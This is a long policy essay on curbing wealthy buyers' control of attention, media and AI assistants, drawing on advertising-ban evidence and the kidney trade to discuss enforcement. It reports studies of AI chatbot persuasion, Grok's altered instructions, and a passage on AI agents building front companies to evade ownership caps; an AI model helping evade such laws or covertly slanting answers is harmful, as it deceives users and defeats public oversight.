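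The person who sells attention is usually not the person who gives it. A television channel sells its viewers' attention to advertisers and gives the viewers programmes in return. A landlord who rents out a wall for a billboard sells the attention of passers-by, who get nothing. The law can make votes inalienable but not attention, because people give attention away whenever they look at something. It can only close or regulate the routes by which buyers reach people.

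### Four ways to buy attention

Software auctions much online advertising space while a page loads. Platforms commonly rank advertisers by what each would pay for a click, multiplied by the chance that the viewer will click. Suppose a bakery would pay $1 a click and 4% of viewers would click, so that each showing of its advertisement is worth 4 cents. A political group whose advertisement attracts only 1% of viewers has to bid more than $4 a click to win. If it bids $10, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, it pays about $4 a click. An AI-rich buyer can therefore win every auction for far less than it could afford, and viewers don't see the bakery's advertisement.

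A buyer can also pay influencers, people with large online followings, to deliver its message. American rules require labels on paid posts about products, but federal election rules generally don't require them on paid posts about candidates. Or the buyer can acquire a newspaper, channel or social network and decide what it carries. The newest method is to place the message inside AI assistants, next to an answer or within it.

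*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that political advertisements on Facebook cost about $25 per thousand showings in 2020, and that the average user in the study saw 23 a week. At that price, showing 23 a week to 240 million Americans for a year would cost about $7.2 billion, roughly what Elon Musk's fortune gained each week in the first nine months of 2026. A purchase that large would raise the price, but other advertisers would have to pay more too.

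### Tobacco, children and billboards

Tobacco has the longest record of advertising bans. In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) used 20 years of data from 22 mostly rich countries and adjusted for cigarette prices, incomes, unemployment and lasting differences between countries. They found that a comprehensive set of bans cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set had little or no effect.

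Saffer (2003) explains in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* that companies respond to a partial ban by moving their spending to the media that remain open. Their advertising then has less effect overall, because each extra dollar spent in one medium achieves less than the last. To estimate the loss, suppose a company divides $100 million equally among five equally good channels, and the effect of each grows with the square root of the money spent on it.

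| Channels left open | Effect of $100 million, compared with no ban | Budget that would restore the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $100 million |
| 4 | 89% | $125 million |
| 2 | 63% | $250 million |
| 1 | 45% | $500 million |
| 0 | None | No budget is enough |

A partial advertising ban restrains an AI-rich buyer less than other advertisers. Such a buyer might spend five times as much to make up for four closed channels, which few tobacco companies would do.

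Tobacco companies shifted their spending after a 1998 legal settlement removed their billboards in the United States. Chaloupka told the government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health that the money had moved into promotion in shops. Researchers in Massachusetts found that cigarette advertising had increased in magazines, especially those with many young readers.

Newer evidence is more favorable to partial bans. A review of 16 studies, reported by BMJ Group in January 2025, linked tobacco advertising bans to 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. Most of the studies looked at partial bans, but most also lacked a direct comparison group. Governments that restrict advertising often raise tobacco taxes or ban indoor smoking as well, so those policies may explain some of the difference.

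Quebec has banned advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. French-speaking children there mostly watch local channels, while English-speaking children also see channels from Ontario and the United States, which the ban doesn't reach. The ban reduced fast-food spending by an estimated US$88 million a year, with families buying fast food less often, based on a comparison of the two groups that also used families in Ontario and households without children as controls. The ban worked where children had few other channels to watch, a condition that is much harder to create now that they watch videos from everywhere.

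Billboard bans protect people who never agreed to see the ads. Vermont, Maine, Hawaii and Alaska forbid most billboards, and São Paulo removed about 15,000 of them after a 2007 law. These governments wanted to improve the scenery, so their bans are poor evidence about advertisers' influence. São Paulo later let companies advertise on bus shelters and street clocks again in return for maintaining them.

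### Britain's ban on political broadcasting

Britain has banned paid political advertising on television since it first allowed commercial channels in 1954, and the Communications Act of 2003 continues the ban for television and radio. The larger parties get free airtime instead. Ministers defended the ban as a way to stop rich people and organisations from buying up airtime. The argument against letting AI-rich buyers outbid everyone else is similar.

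Beyond elections, the ban covers any attempt to influence opinion on "a matter of public controversy", whoever pays. Lewis (2014), in *Animal Defenders International v UK*, describes how it stopped an animal rights group from broadcasting a film that showed a girl and a chimpanzee in a cage. The group took its case to the European Court of Human Rights, which had ruled against a similar Swiss ban in 2001.

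In April 2013 the court upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight. The majority gave great weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. They accepted that a cap on spending might fail because political organisations could set up front groups, each with its own allowance. They also accepted that judging each advertisement separately would cause uncertainty and lawsuits. The group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet. The dissenting judges answered that other European countries managed with milder rules, and that a ban the court had found unnecessary in Switzerland could hardly be necessary in Britain.

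*The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) points out that the ban does not apply online. In 2013 the majority found insufficient evidence that the internet had become more influential than broadcasting. That view is harder to defend now. A buyer shut out of British television can spend without limit on online advertising between elections.

### What happened when the advertisements disappeared

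Allcott and colleagues tested how much online political advertising matters by removing it. From September 24 to November 3, 2020, they replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with other advertisements. Another Facebook group lost only the political advertisements that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. Including the control groups, 36,906 people took part on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study but could not block its results.

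Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. One likely reason is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Democrats and Republicans saw mainly their own party's advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer advertisements than decided voters. Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% were appeals for money and only 26% were meant to persuade.

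The result offers limited reassurance about a very rich buyer, because an advertising effect too small for a large experiment to detect can still decide a close election. Allcott and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 30 net votes per $1,000, so a vote could still cost as little as $33. They cite an estimate of $170 a vote for television. In 2020, about 43,000 votes in three states separated Joe Biden from a tie in the Electoral College. At $170 each, those votes would have cost $7.3 million, if a campaign had known where to find them and its opponents had not responded.

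The experiment also covered only the last weeks of a bitter presidential race, when few people were open to persuasion. Advertising may have a larger effect earlier in a race, or when voters barely know the candidates.

### How Europe's disclosure law became a ban

The European Union tried to make political advertising more transparent and ended up with much less of it. Its regulation, which applied in full from October 10, 2025, restricts targeting and requires political advertisements to carry details of who paid, how much, and how the advertiser chose its audience. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the rules apply to broadcasters, newspapers and influencers as well as online platforms.

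Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than meet its requirements. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta called the requirements unworkable. Meta also stopped carrying advertisements on social issues, though politicians and everyone else could still post for free.

Centre-left and centre-right parties lost the most from the ban. *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, found that they accounted for at least half of party spending on Meta's platforms in eight of ten EU countries. Small parties for pensioners or animal rights, and local candidates who needed to reach a single town, also lost a cheap way to reach their voters.

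The gains went to people who could attract attention without paying. The monitoring group Who Targets Me reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that political advertisers spent about €14 million online in the three months before Germany's 2025 election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75%, or less than €400,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about five times as much. The group argues that the loss of advertising shifted the balance towards the AfD and probably helped shape the result in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026.

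That claim goes further than the evidence. If removing six weeks of advertisements changed almost nothing in the United States, removing them in Germany may not have changed much either. But the AfD gave up less than its rivals, and platforms' own software still spreads posts that provoke strong reactions.

Some political advertisements also got past the bans. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ran 121 of them for five AI-generated videos. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found that Meta kept removing the advertisements but the page kept reposting them, in 96% of cases by the next day, so the campaign ran almost without a break for 50 days. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements that monitors reported to it.

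Transparency also suffered when Google deleted seven years of records of European political advertising. In the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc tracked 65 campaigns that reported their own spending, and only 43 named the media they had used. A public EU database opened as a voluntary pilot a year later, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) found that in ordinary advertising, too, advertisers still know too little to avoid funding fraud and disinformation, and warned that AI could make this worse.

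### The case for leaving speech alone

Germany's experience supports an old objection that advertising bans leave attention as unequal as before and remove one of the few ways a newcomer can get any. Ministers make the news by doing their jobs, and film stars and billionaires can reach an audience with a single post. An unknown candidate with a good idea and $50,000 can buy advertising to be heard, unless it is banned. Elon Musk has more than 200 million followers on a network he controls, so a ban on political advertising would barely reduce his reach.

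Bans on political advertising also stop people who threaten nobody from advertising. Britain's ban stopped an advertisement by Make Poverty History, an anti-poverty campaign. In the Swiss case of 2001, the meat industry could advertise meat because the law treated that as commerce, but an animal rights group could not pay to reply because the law treated its answer as political. The people who decide which messages count as political already hold power. When France tightened its rules on political messages in 2019, Twitter became so cautious that it refused a government advertisement urging people to register to vote.

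There is also an objection in principle to banning political advertising. Advertising tries to persuade, and people can ignore it. If a government stops citizens from hearing an argument because they might believe it, it treats them as unfit to judge, even though it trusts them to elect it. A ban on tobacco advertising can aim to reduce smoking, but a ban on political advertising has no comparable goal, because nobody can say which opinions fewer people should hold.

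This is a strong case against total bans and against rules that restrict poor groups as well as rich ones. It is a weaker case against capping each buyer's spending. People can't weigh an argument that a richer advertiser has crowded out, and the bakery's customers did not choose to see less of the bakery. Free airtime would also help the newcomer more than a right to bid against an AI-rich buyer.

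### Buying the outlet instead

A buyer who owns a media outlet doesn't need to buy advertising to reach its audience. In March 2025, Musk's xAI bought his social network X in a share deal that valued X at $33 billion. That August, David Ellison's company Skydance took over Paramount, which owns CBS News. Most of the backing came from his father, Larry Ellison, whose fortune had risen sharply because of Oracle's AI contracts. In December, Paramount bid about $108 billion for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, and the elder Ellison personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of it. Warner accepted a higher offer in February 2026. In January 2026, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi AI investor MGX each took 15% of TikTok's American business, after a US law had forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of it.

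Owners don't always change what an outlet publishes. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) found that American newspapers' political slant followed their readers' views and had little to do with who owned them. An owner who wants profit gives readers what they like, but an AI-rich buyer can afford to lose the revenue those readers bring in. Martin and McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019) compared television stations that the Sinclair group bought in 2017 with others in the same cities. The purchased stations' coverage moved to the right and included about a quarter more national politics, at the expense of local politics, even though the stations lost some viewers as a result.

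Slanted coverage can move votes. Cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in some towns before others, and *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this difference to estimate that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it by 2000.

Hungary shows that media control has limits. In 2018, pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a foundation close to Viktor Orbán's government, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. A ban on selling media outlets would not have covered these gifts. Yet in April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's party, which won two-thirds of the seats. Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, think that the media system misled the government about its rival's appeal. Magyar also campaigned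 on prices, corruption and public services, which voters could judge from their own experience. But Orbán had won the previous four elections, so voters may take many years to see through such a system.

Ownership caps can keep media outlets under separate owners for as long as the caps last. Until 1996, American law let one company own about 40 radio stations. After Congress removed that limit, Clear Channel grew from roughly 40 stations to about 1,200 within a few years. A television cap still bars a company from owning stations that together reach more than 39% of households. But regulators count only half the households that some stations reach, and the cap does not cover cable channels or social networks. In 2025 the broadcaster Nexstar agreed to buy a rival, which would give it stations reaching about 80% of households, and asked for a waiver of the cap.

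Germany's cap is meant to count audiences across media. A television company with 30% of the national audience may not expand further. When the newspaper publisher Axel Springer tried to buy a large television group, the commission that enforces the cap counted Springer's papers as extra television audience, put the total at 42% and blocked the purchase in January 2006. Springer gave up the bid. Courts later ruled that the commission had gone beyond the law, so counting across media needs a clear formula in the statute.

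The economist Andrea Prat proposed a measure of attention share in *Media Power* (2018). He divides each person's attention among the news sources they use, then averages each source's share across everyone. Suppose 400 people in a town of 1,000 get all their news from one AI assistant, and the other 600 divide their time equally among the assistant, a newspaper and a television channel. The assistant's attention share is 40% plus a third of 60%, or 60%. A cap on attention share would apply to the combined share of a social network, a channel and an assistant if they had the same owner.

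### Advertising and persuasion inside AI assistants

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Google sells ads alongside AI answers in its search engine, while Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free.

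Separating answers from advertisements matters because people have trouble noticing when the two are mixed. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot, some versions of which worked product promotions into their replies. Participants struggled to spot the promotions and rated the unlabelled replies more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative.

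AI systems can also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade raised its effectiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, so a buyer would not need much personal data. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

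*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested this using real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of earlier campaign videos. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These experiments used older models, so current ones may be more persuasive.

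But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Campaigns would find it hard to get voters to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) allows for this and estimates that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is not dramatic, and Chen and colleagues thought ordinary campaigning was still easier to expand.

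The owner of a popular assistant avoids most of that cost because people already bring the assistant questions every day. In May 2025 xAI's assistant, Grok, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, but they would have had little chance of noticing a slight, consistent preference for one party's arguments.

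### Which channels to close

The four questions have the same answers for paid political advertising as for independent campaign spending. Control of a media outlet or an AI assistant is harder to undo.

| Question | Control of major news outlets or social networks | Control of a widely used assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | Yes, through what people hear about | Yes, through advice as well as news |
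| Harm to people who did not sell? | Yes, and people who avoid the outlet still live under the result | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Fixed supply? | Outlets no, their audience yes | Assistants no, users' time yes |
| Hard to undo? | Often, since an owner can influence the rules on ownership | Often, because users may never notice |

Ordinary advertising can stay on the market. Bans suit advertising for products that do serious harm and advertising to audiences too young to recognise a sales pitch, and they should cover every channel that advertisers could move to. Political advertising should stay legal, with free airtime for candidates and some for campaign groups. The cap on campaign spending should extend to paid influencers and to political advertising between elections, and it should be high enough that a group like Animal Defenders International would never come close to it. Disclosure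 rules should be simple enough for platforms to keep selling political advertising space.

A cap on each media owner's share of public attention would let a rich buyer save a failing newspaper but not also acquire the channels and networks that compete with it. The cap should apply to gifts as well as sales. Assistants could carry labelled advertisements beside their answers, but nobody should be able to pay to change an answer. The rule also has to stop an assistant's owner from changing answers to promote its own politics or products, which it can do without paying anyone. Outside auditors would need to compare answers over time to check that the owner complies.

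## What makes a ban hold or fail

Limits on what an AI-rich buyer may purchase block trades that both sides want, so some buyers and sellers will look for ways around them. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the kidney trade. Buying a kidney doesn't give anyone control over a society, but nearly every country bans kidney sales and one allows them, and both policies have lasted long enough to show where they fail.

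### The ban on selling kidneys

In 1984 the United States made it a crime to pay for organs, and Iran is now the only country where people may legally sell a kidney. Donors supply far fewer kidneys than patients need. The Global Observatory on Donation and Transplantation's *International Report on Organ Donation and Transplantation Activities* (2025) counts 110,467 kidney transplants in 2024 and estimates that transplants of all organs meet at most a tenth of the world's need. American surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, while more than 90,000 people were still waiting, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). In 2024, 3,743 people were taken off the American waiting list because they had died and 4,901 because they had become too sick, according to SRTR, a registry of transplant patients.

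Authorities clearly miss most illegal kidney sales. *Ending the organ trade* cites a 2007 estimate that purchased kidneys account for about 10% of kidney transplants. That share of the 2024 total would be 11,000 a year. In Pakistan the share may be about half, according to *Barriers to Renal Transplant in Pakistan*. A United Nations report covered by AFP found only 100 reported cases of trafficking for organ removal from 2014 to 2017, or 25 a year. These figures suggest one reported case for every 440 purchased kidneys, though that ratio is very rough because the estimate is old and one case can involve many kidneys.

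Illegal kidney sales are hard to detect because the operation is legal and only the payment is a crime, and both sides have reason to hide the payment. *Kidney sales by migrants* adds that many sellers lack valid papers and so avoid reporting abuse. Roth, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *Criminal, Legal, and Ethical Kidney Donation and Transplantation*, conclude that long efforts to eliminate the illegal markets have failed, although most people find them repugnant.

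### Iran's legal market

Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A charity called the Kidney Foundation matches patients with sellers, and the two sides agree on a price above an official minimum. The government pays for the operation and adds a small reward. *Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) examines 436 sales in Mashhad between 2011 and 2018. The average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. The sellers were mostly poor young married men. The buyers weren't rich either, and 47% of them were unemployed.

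*Kidneys for Sale?* (Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues, 2022) notes that Iran is the only country that reports having eliminated its waiting list for kidneys. Moeindarbari and Feizi point out that patients there still wait for months. But they wait much less than Americans, who spend an average of about four and a half years on dialysis before a transplant.

How sellers felt about selling a kidney depends on when researchers asked them. *Compensated Living Kidney Donation in Iran* (Heidary Rouchi, Mahdavi-Mazdeh and Zamyadi, 2009) surveyed 600 donors, nearly all unrelated to the patient, before they left hospital. Of these, 86.5% were completely satisfied and 1.5% had regrets, but the researchers warned that this was not the best time to ask. *Iranian kidney donors* (2001) surveyed 100 donors, nearly all of them sellers, and 75% had achieved none of the goals they sold a kidney for. Three-quarters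 thought the law should ban sales. If they had another chance, 60% would rather borrow from a loan shark and 39% would rather beg.

Other surveys fall in between. In *Assessing quality of life of kidney donors in Tehran in 2012-2013*, 31% of donors regretted their decision, and *A fair exchange* cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 22% did. Donors elsewhere usually report less regret. The review *Living Kidney Donation* cites a rate of 2.1% among more than 800 donors, but 24% in a German study. The evidence suggests that many Iranian sellers gained little, but a better test would compare them with equally poor people who kept both kidneys.

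Legalizing payment hasn't ended evasion either. In Shiraz, the rules forbid paying more than the official price. Patients and sellers sign a statement that they have obeyed, then the patients secretly pay the sellers extra.

### Whether the public supports the ban

A ban depends on people who refuse to take part and report those who do. Alvin Roth compares hiring a killer with buying drugs (Stanford University, 2026). The law punishes both severely, but the ban on drugs works far less well because demand is strong and the people involved don't see themselves as victims. Someone who asks around for a killer is likely to meet a person who calls the police.

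*Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* models why some bans hold and others fail. A ban with mild penalties can end a market if enough people disapprove of the trade and are willing to punish those who take part. Otherwise, the market becomes exponentially harder to end as it grows and ages. A government should therefore ban a purchase before many people depend on the trade.

Legislators often misjudge how much support a ban has. *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020) reports a survey of people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. It covered prostitution, paid surrogacy and an unpaid exchange of kidneys between couples in a rich country and a poor one, but not the sale of kidneys. Most respondents in all four countries wanted surrogacy and the kidney exchange to be legal, although Germany and Spain ban surrogacy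 and restrict kidney exchange. Opponents of legalisation didn't feel more strongly than supporters about either. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups shape such laws while most people pay little attention.

In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. They randomly varied the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), whether donors received cash or benefits such as tax credits, and whether the patient or a public agency paid. Respondents said whether they would support the system at each of five possible increases in transplants. On average, 57% supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it met all demand.

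Most people's views on paying for kidneys did not depend on the number of transplants. About 46% always favoured payment and 21% always opposed it, while 18% switched to supporting it once the gain in transplants was large enough. The amount paid made no difference, but support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid instead of a public agency, mainly because people were concerned about whether the kidneys would go to patients fairly.

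Many Americans, then, object less to paying the seller than to letting a patient's money decide who gets the kidney. Hild and Schmidhäuser, economists in Mannheim, likewise suggest that people may resist a repugnant trade less if the economic gap between its two sides narrows. Limits on AI-rich buyers might therefore appeal to people who otherwise like markets, though attitudes to kidneys may not carry over to farms or ports.

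Many more people also have a reason to report a buyout than a kidney sale. The buyer and seller of a kidney both want to keep the sale secret, and few others notice it. If one owner buys up the valley's farms, the neighbours stand to lose and can see who runs them. A ban on selling farms to that owner should therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on selling kidneys, as long as neighbours can find out who really owns the land.

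### Five ways a ban leaks

| Leak | Known cases | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal sale | Secret transplants in Pakistan | Patients who need aftercare but have no record of surgery |
| Disguised payment | Side payments in Shiraz; the "loan" to Judge Manton | Declared prices that cluster at the legal limit; loans that nobody repays |
| Lawful substitute | Kidney exchange; tobacco promotion in shops after the loss of billboards | Rapid growth in a neighbouring trade, such as long leases after a cap on ownership |
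| Move abroad | Foreign clinics for transplants and surrogacy | Residents who return with what they couldn't buy at home; a new foreign owner of a local company's parent |
| Front buyers | Outsiders who posed as community residents in Sinaloa | Separate owners who share an address, a lender or a pattern of votes |

Raids can disrupt an illegal trade without ending it. *Organ trade network busted* (Mughal, 2026) reports that Pakistani investigators held five suspects in an organ trade case in October 2026 and froze property worth 87.5 million rupees. The following month, a Russian court sentenced Boris Wolfman, an Israeli, to 12 years in prison. According to *Bu işin "kralı" olarak anılıyordu!* (Haberler, 2026), his network used an illegal clinic in Kosovo to take kidneys from people in financial trouble, and sold each kidney for at least €80,000. Turkey had caught and deported him the year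 before, so the case involved at least four countries.

Governments have trouble closing foreign routes alone. German and Spanish couples hire surrogates abroad and then struggle to bring the children home, but courts are finding ways to let them, partly because nobody can undo the birth. The United States is stricter about sex with minors and prosecutes Americans for it even if the act was legal where it took place. International agreement is also slow. The World Health Organization's board put off a global transplant strategy until 2027, partly over fears of trafficking, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO to Overhaul Global Emergency Care Strategy*. A buyer can also acquire farmland by buying the foreign company that owns it, so a cap on holdings has to count land owned through a parent company.

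A ban can still work when buyers have a lawful substitute. In 2007 the US House of Representatives voted 422 to 0 to confirm that the ban on paying for organs doesn't cover kidney exchange. Lawmakers should ban a substitute only if it gives the buyer the same power as the purchase they banned. A 99-year lease on the valley's farms would give the buyer that power, but a contract to buy one year's harvest wouldn't.

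### What AI agents make cheaper

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will help both those who evade a ban and those who enforce it. A buyer can use them to set up front companies, write a separate offer to each of 1,000 families and search the laws of many countries for gaps. The buyer also needs fewer human accomplices who might reveal the scheme.

Suppose no one may own more than 20 of the valley's farms, and a buyer uses 20 fronts to hold 400. If each front has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposing one leads investigators to the rest, the scheme has a 64% chance of failing (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI agents do the paperwork and cut each front's risk to 1%, that chance falls to 18%.

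Enforcers can use the same tools to read every contract instead of a sample, and to match land records against company, loan and tax records. If this raised each front's risk to 10%, the scheme would fail 88% of the time. But enforcers need legal access to those records, and the buyer can probably afford more and better agents than a land registry can. The law can partly make up for this by requiring buyers to declare who supplied the money and to keep their agents' instructions and logs, a record that a private conversation between two conspirators may not leave.

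### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if its expected cost exceeds the gain. For a gain *G* and a chance of detection *p*, the penalty must exceed *G*/*p*. Deterring a buyer who gains $1 billion and faces a 10% chance of detection takes a penalty above $10 billion. For a voter who sells a vote for $100 and faces a 1% chance, the penalty must be above $10,000.

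Few courts would fine someone $10,000 over a $100 payment, and many sellers couldn't pay that much. The buyer could also promise to cover the fines, which would cost an average of only $100 per seller, or $50,100 for 501 votes.

Fines on buyers can also fail, because a front company that owns one farm can't pay $10 billion, and an owner who can pay still controls the valley afterwards. Courts can instead *void* the purchase, treating it as if it had never happened. The buyer then keeps the gain only if nobody detects the purchase, so the extra fine needed to deter the buyer falls to *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

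| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the buyer keeps the purchase | Fine needed if a court voids it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $99 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

When detection is unlikely, voiding a purchase barely reduces the fine needed to deter buyers, because most of them are never caught. Its main advantage is that it ends the buyer's control, even if the buyer is a front company with no other assets. A purchase can also be voided years later. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding it each year and the law sets no time limit, they have a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. The buyer should also have to hand over the profits made before the purchase was voided, because otherwise a late discovery would cost them little.

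Some sales, such as those of kidneys and personal data, cannot be reversed. Sales of companies are hard to reverse because workers and customers may depend on the new owner. Forcing the new owner to sell to someone else usually does less damage than returning the company to its former owner, though it took years with Newport Wafer Fab.

A law that voids a sale must also settle who keeps the money. If sellers have to repay it, those who have spent it will stay silent. The law could instead let the first seller who reports an illegal scheme keep the payment and get the farm back. A buyer who needs 900 farms would then have to trust 900 people. If each had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be over 99.9%. Some sellers might use this rule to trap honest buyers, so buyers should be able to get official clearance before they pay.

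The law can prevent buyers of some goods from checking that they got what they paid for, as the secret ballot does with votes. This doesn't work for land, because the public needs to know who owns it. But courts can refuse to enforce a secret agreement between a buyer and a front who holds the land for them. A front who legally owns a $500,000 farm might then decide to keep it. An AI agent that obeys the buyer would not, so the law shouldn't let AI agents hold land in their own name.

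### What sellers lose

Bans take income from people who wanted to sell. A ban on kidney sales would cost a poor Iranian seller about $4,400, and Moeindarbari and Feizi point out that the market didn't cause the poverty that leads people to sell. The loss is smaller where the trade is illegal, since sellers seldom get all the money they were promised. *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a review of interview studies, found that sellers in India and Pakistan who hoped to escape debt often fell further into it, and that poor health made it harder for them to work.

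Governments have tried to support donors without opening a full market, with mixed results. Several American states offer donors leave or tax breaks. Moeindarbari and Feizi cite one study in which a tax incentive raised kidney donations from unrelated donors in New York, and another in which such laws increased bone marrow donations but not organ donations. In 2022 New York legislators debated bills to remove donors' remaining financial losses, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. *A fair exchange* goes further, arguing that England should compensate donors without copying Iran's system.

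Iran's government reward for kidney sellers has stayed at 10 million rials, which was worth about $1,200 when the reward began and $150 by 2022. Patients now bear most of the cost. Sellers also get only one year of health insurance, although Heidary Rouchi and colleagues recommend lifetime cover. Any compensation should therefore rise with prices and continue for as long as the harm lasts.

It is hard to decide whether to compensate the valley's families for losing the high offer or only for a fall in the ordinary price. Suppose farms normally sell for $500,000, the AI-rich buyer offers $1 million, and a cap lowers the ordinary price to $480,000. Replacing the lost premium on all 1,000 farms would cost $500 million, while making up the fall in the ordinary price would cost $20 million.

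The smaller payment is fairer, because much of the premium was for control over the neighbours, which no family had a right to sell. If the government promised to replace the premium, a buyer could also make enormous offers it never expected to complete, until the government could no longer afford the ban. Families who urgently need to sell still deserve help, and a public land fund could buy their farms at the ordinary price and resell them under the cap.

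### Drafting a ban and testing it

A legislature can work through the following steps in order.

1. **State the harm and the quantity that causes it.** One farm may be harmless, while 20 farms or a third of the wells may be too many.
2. **Define the forbidden result, not just the sale.** Include gifts, leases, loans, options, agreements to vote together and purchases of a parent company.
3. **Meet the ordinary need lawfully.** Retiring farmers need buyers, just as patients need kidneys.
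4. **Ask the people who would have to obey or report.** If most of them oppose the ban, a cap or a tax may work better.
5. **Choose the remedy.** Void the purchase where possible, recover the profits, and set fines using a low estimate of the chance of detection. Add prison for organisers.
6. **Protect people who report,** and let honest buyers ask for clearance in advance.
7. **Compensate for losses below the ordinary price,** and adjust the payments for inflation.
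8. **Pay for enforcement.** One part-time lawyer, as for Maryland's privacy law, is too few.
9. **Record the starting position.** Note prices, leases, loans, gifts and the largest holdings, and choose a similar place without the ban for comparison.
10. **Apply the rule from the day of its announcement,** so that buyers can't rush to complete their purchases before it takes effect.

The number of prosecutions after a year will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that people obeyed or that nobody looked. A better check is for a separate team to register, say, 50 disguised test purchases and count how many the enforcers find. If they find five, the best estimate of the detection rate is 10%, but with so small a test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The fine needed to deter a buyer with $1 billion to gain, on top of voiding the purchase,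 could therefore be anywhere from about $3.5 billion to $30 billion. A larger test would narrow the range.

The government should then compare the largest holdings, including those of suspected fronts, with their size at the start and with the largest holdings in the similar place it chose, where no ban applied. If one owner's share has grown through leases or foreign companies, the government should close that route before others copy it. If buyers have moved to a harmless substitute, it can leave them alone. If the largest holdings have grown as fast as those in the place without a ban, and better enforcement is unlikely to change that, it should replace the ban with another limit, because the ban is reducing sellers' income without protecting their neighbours.
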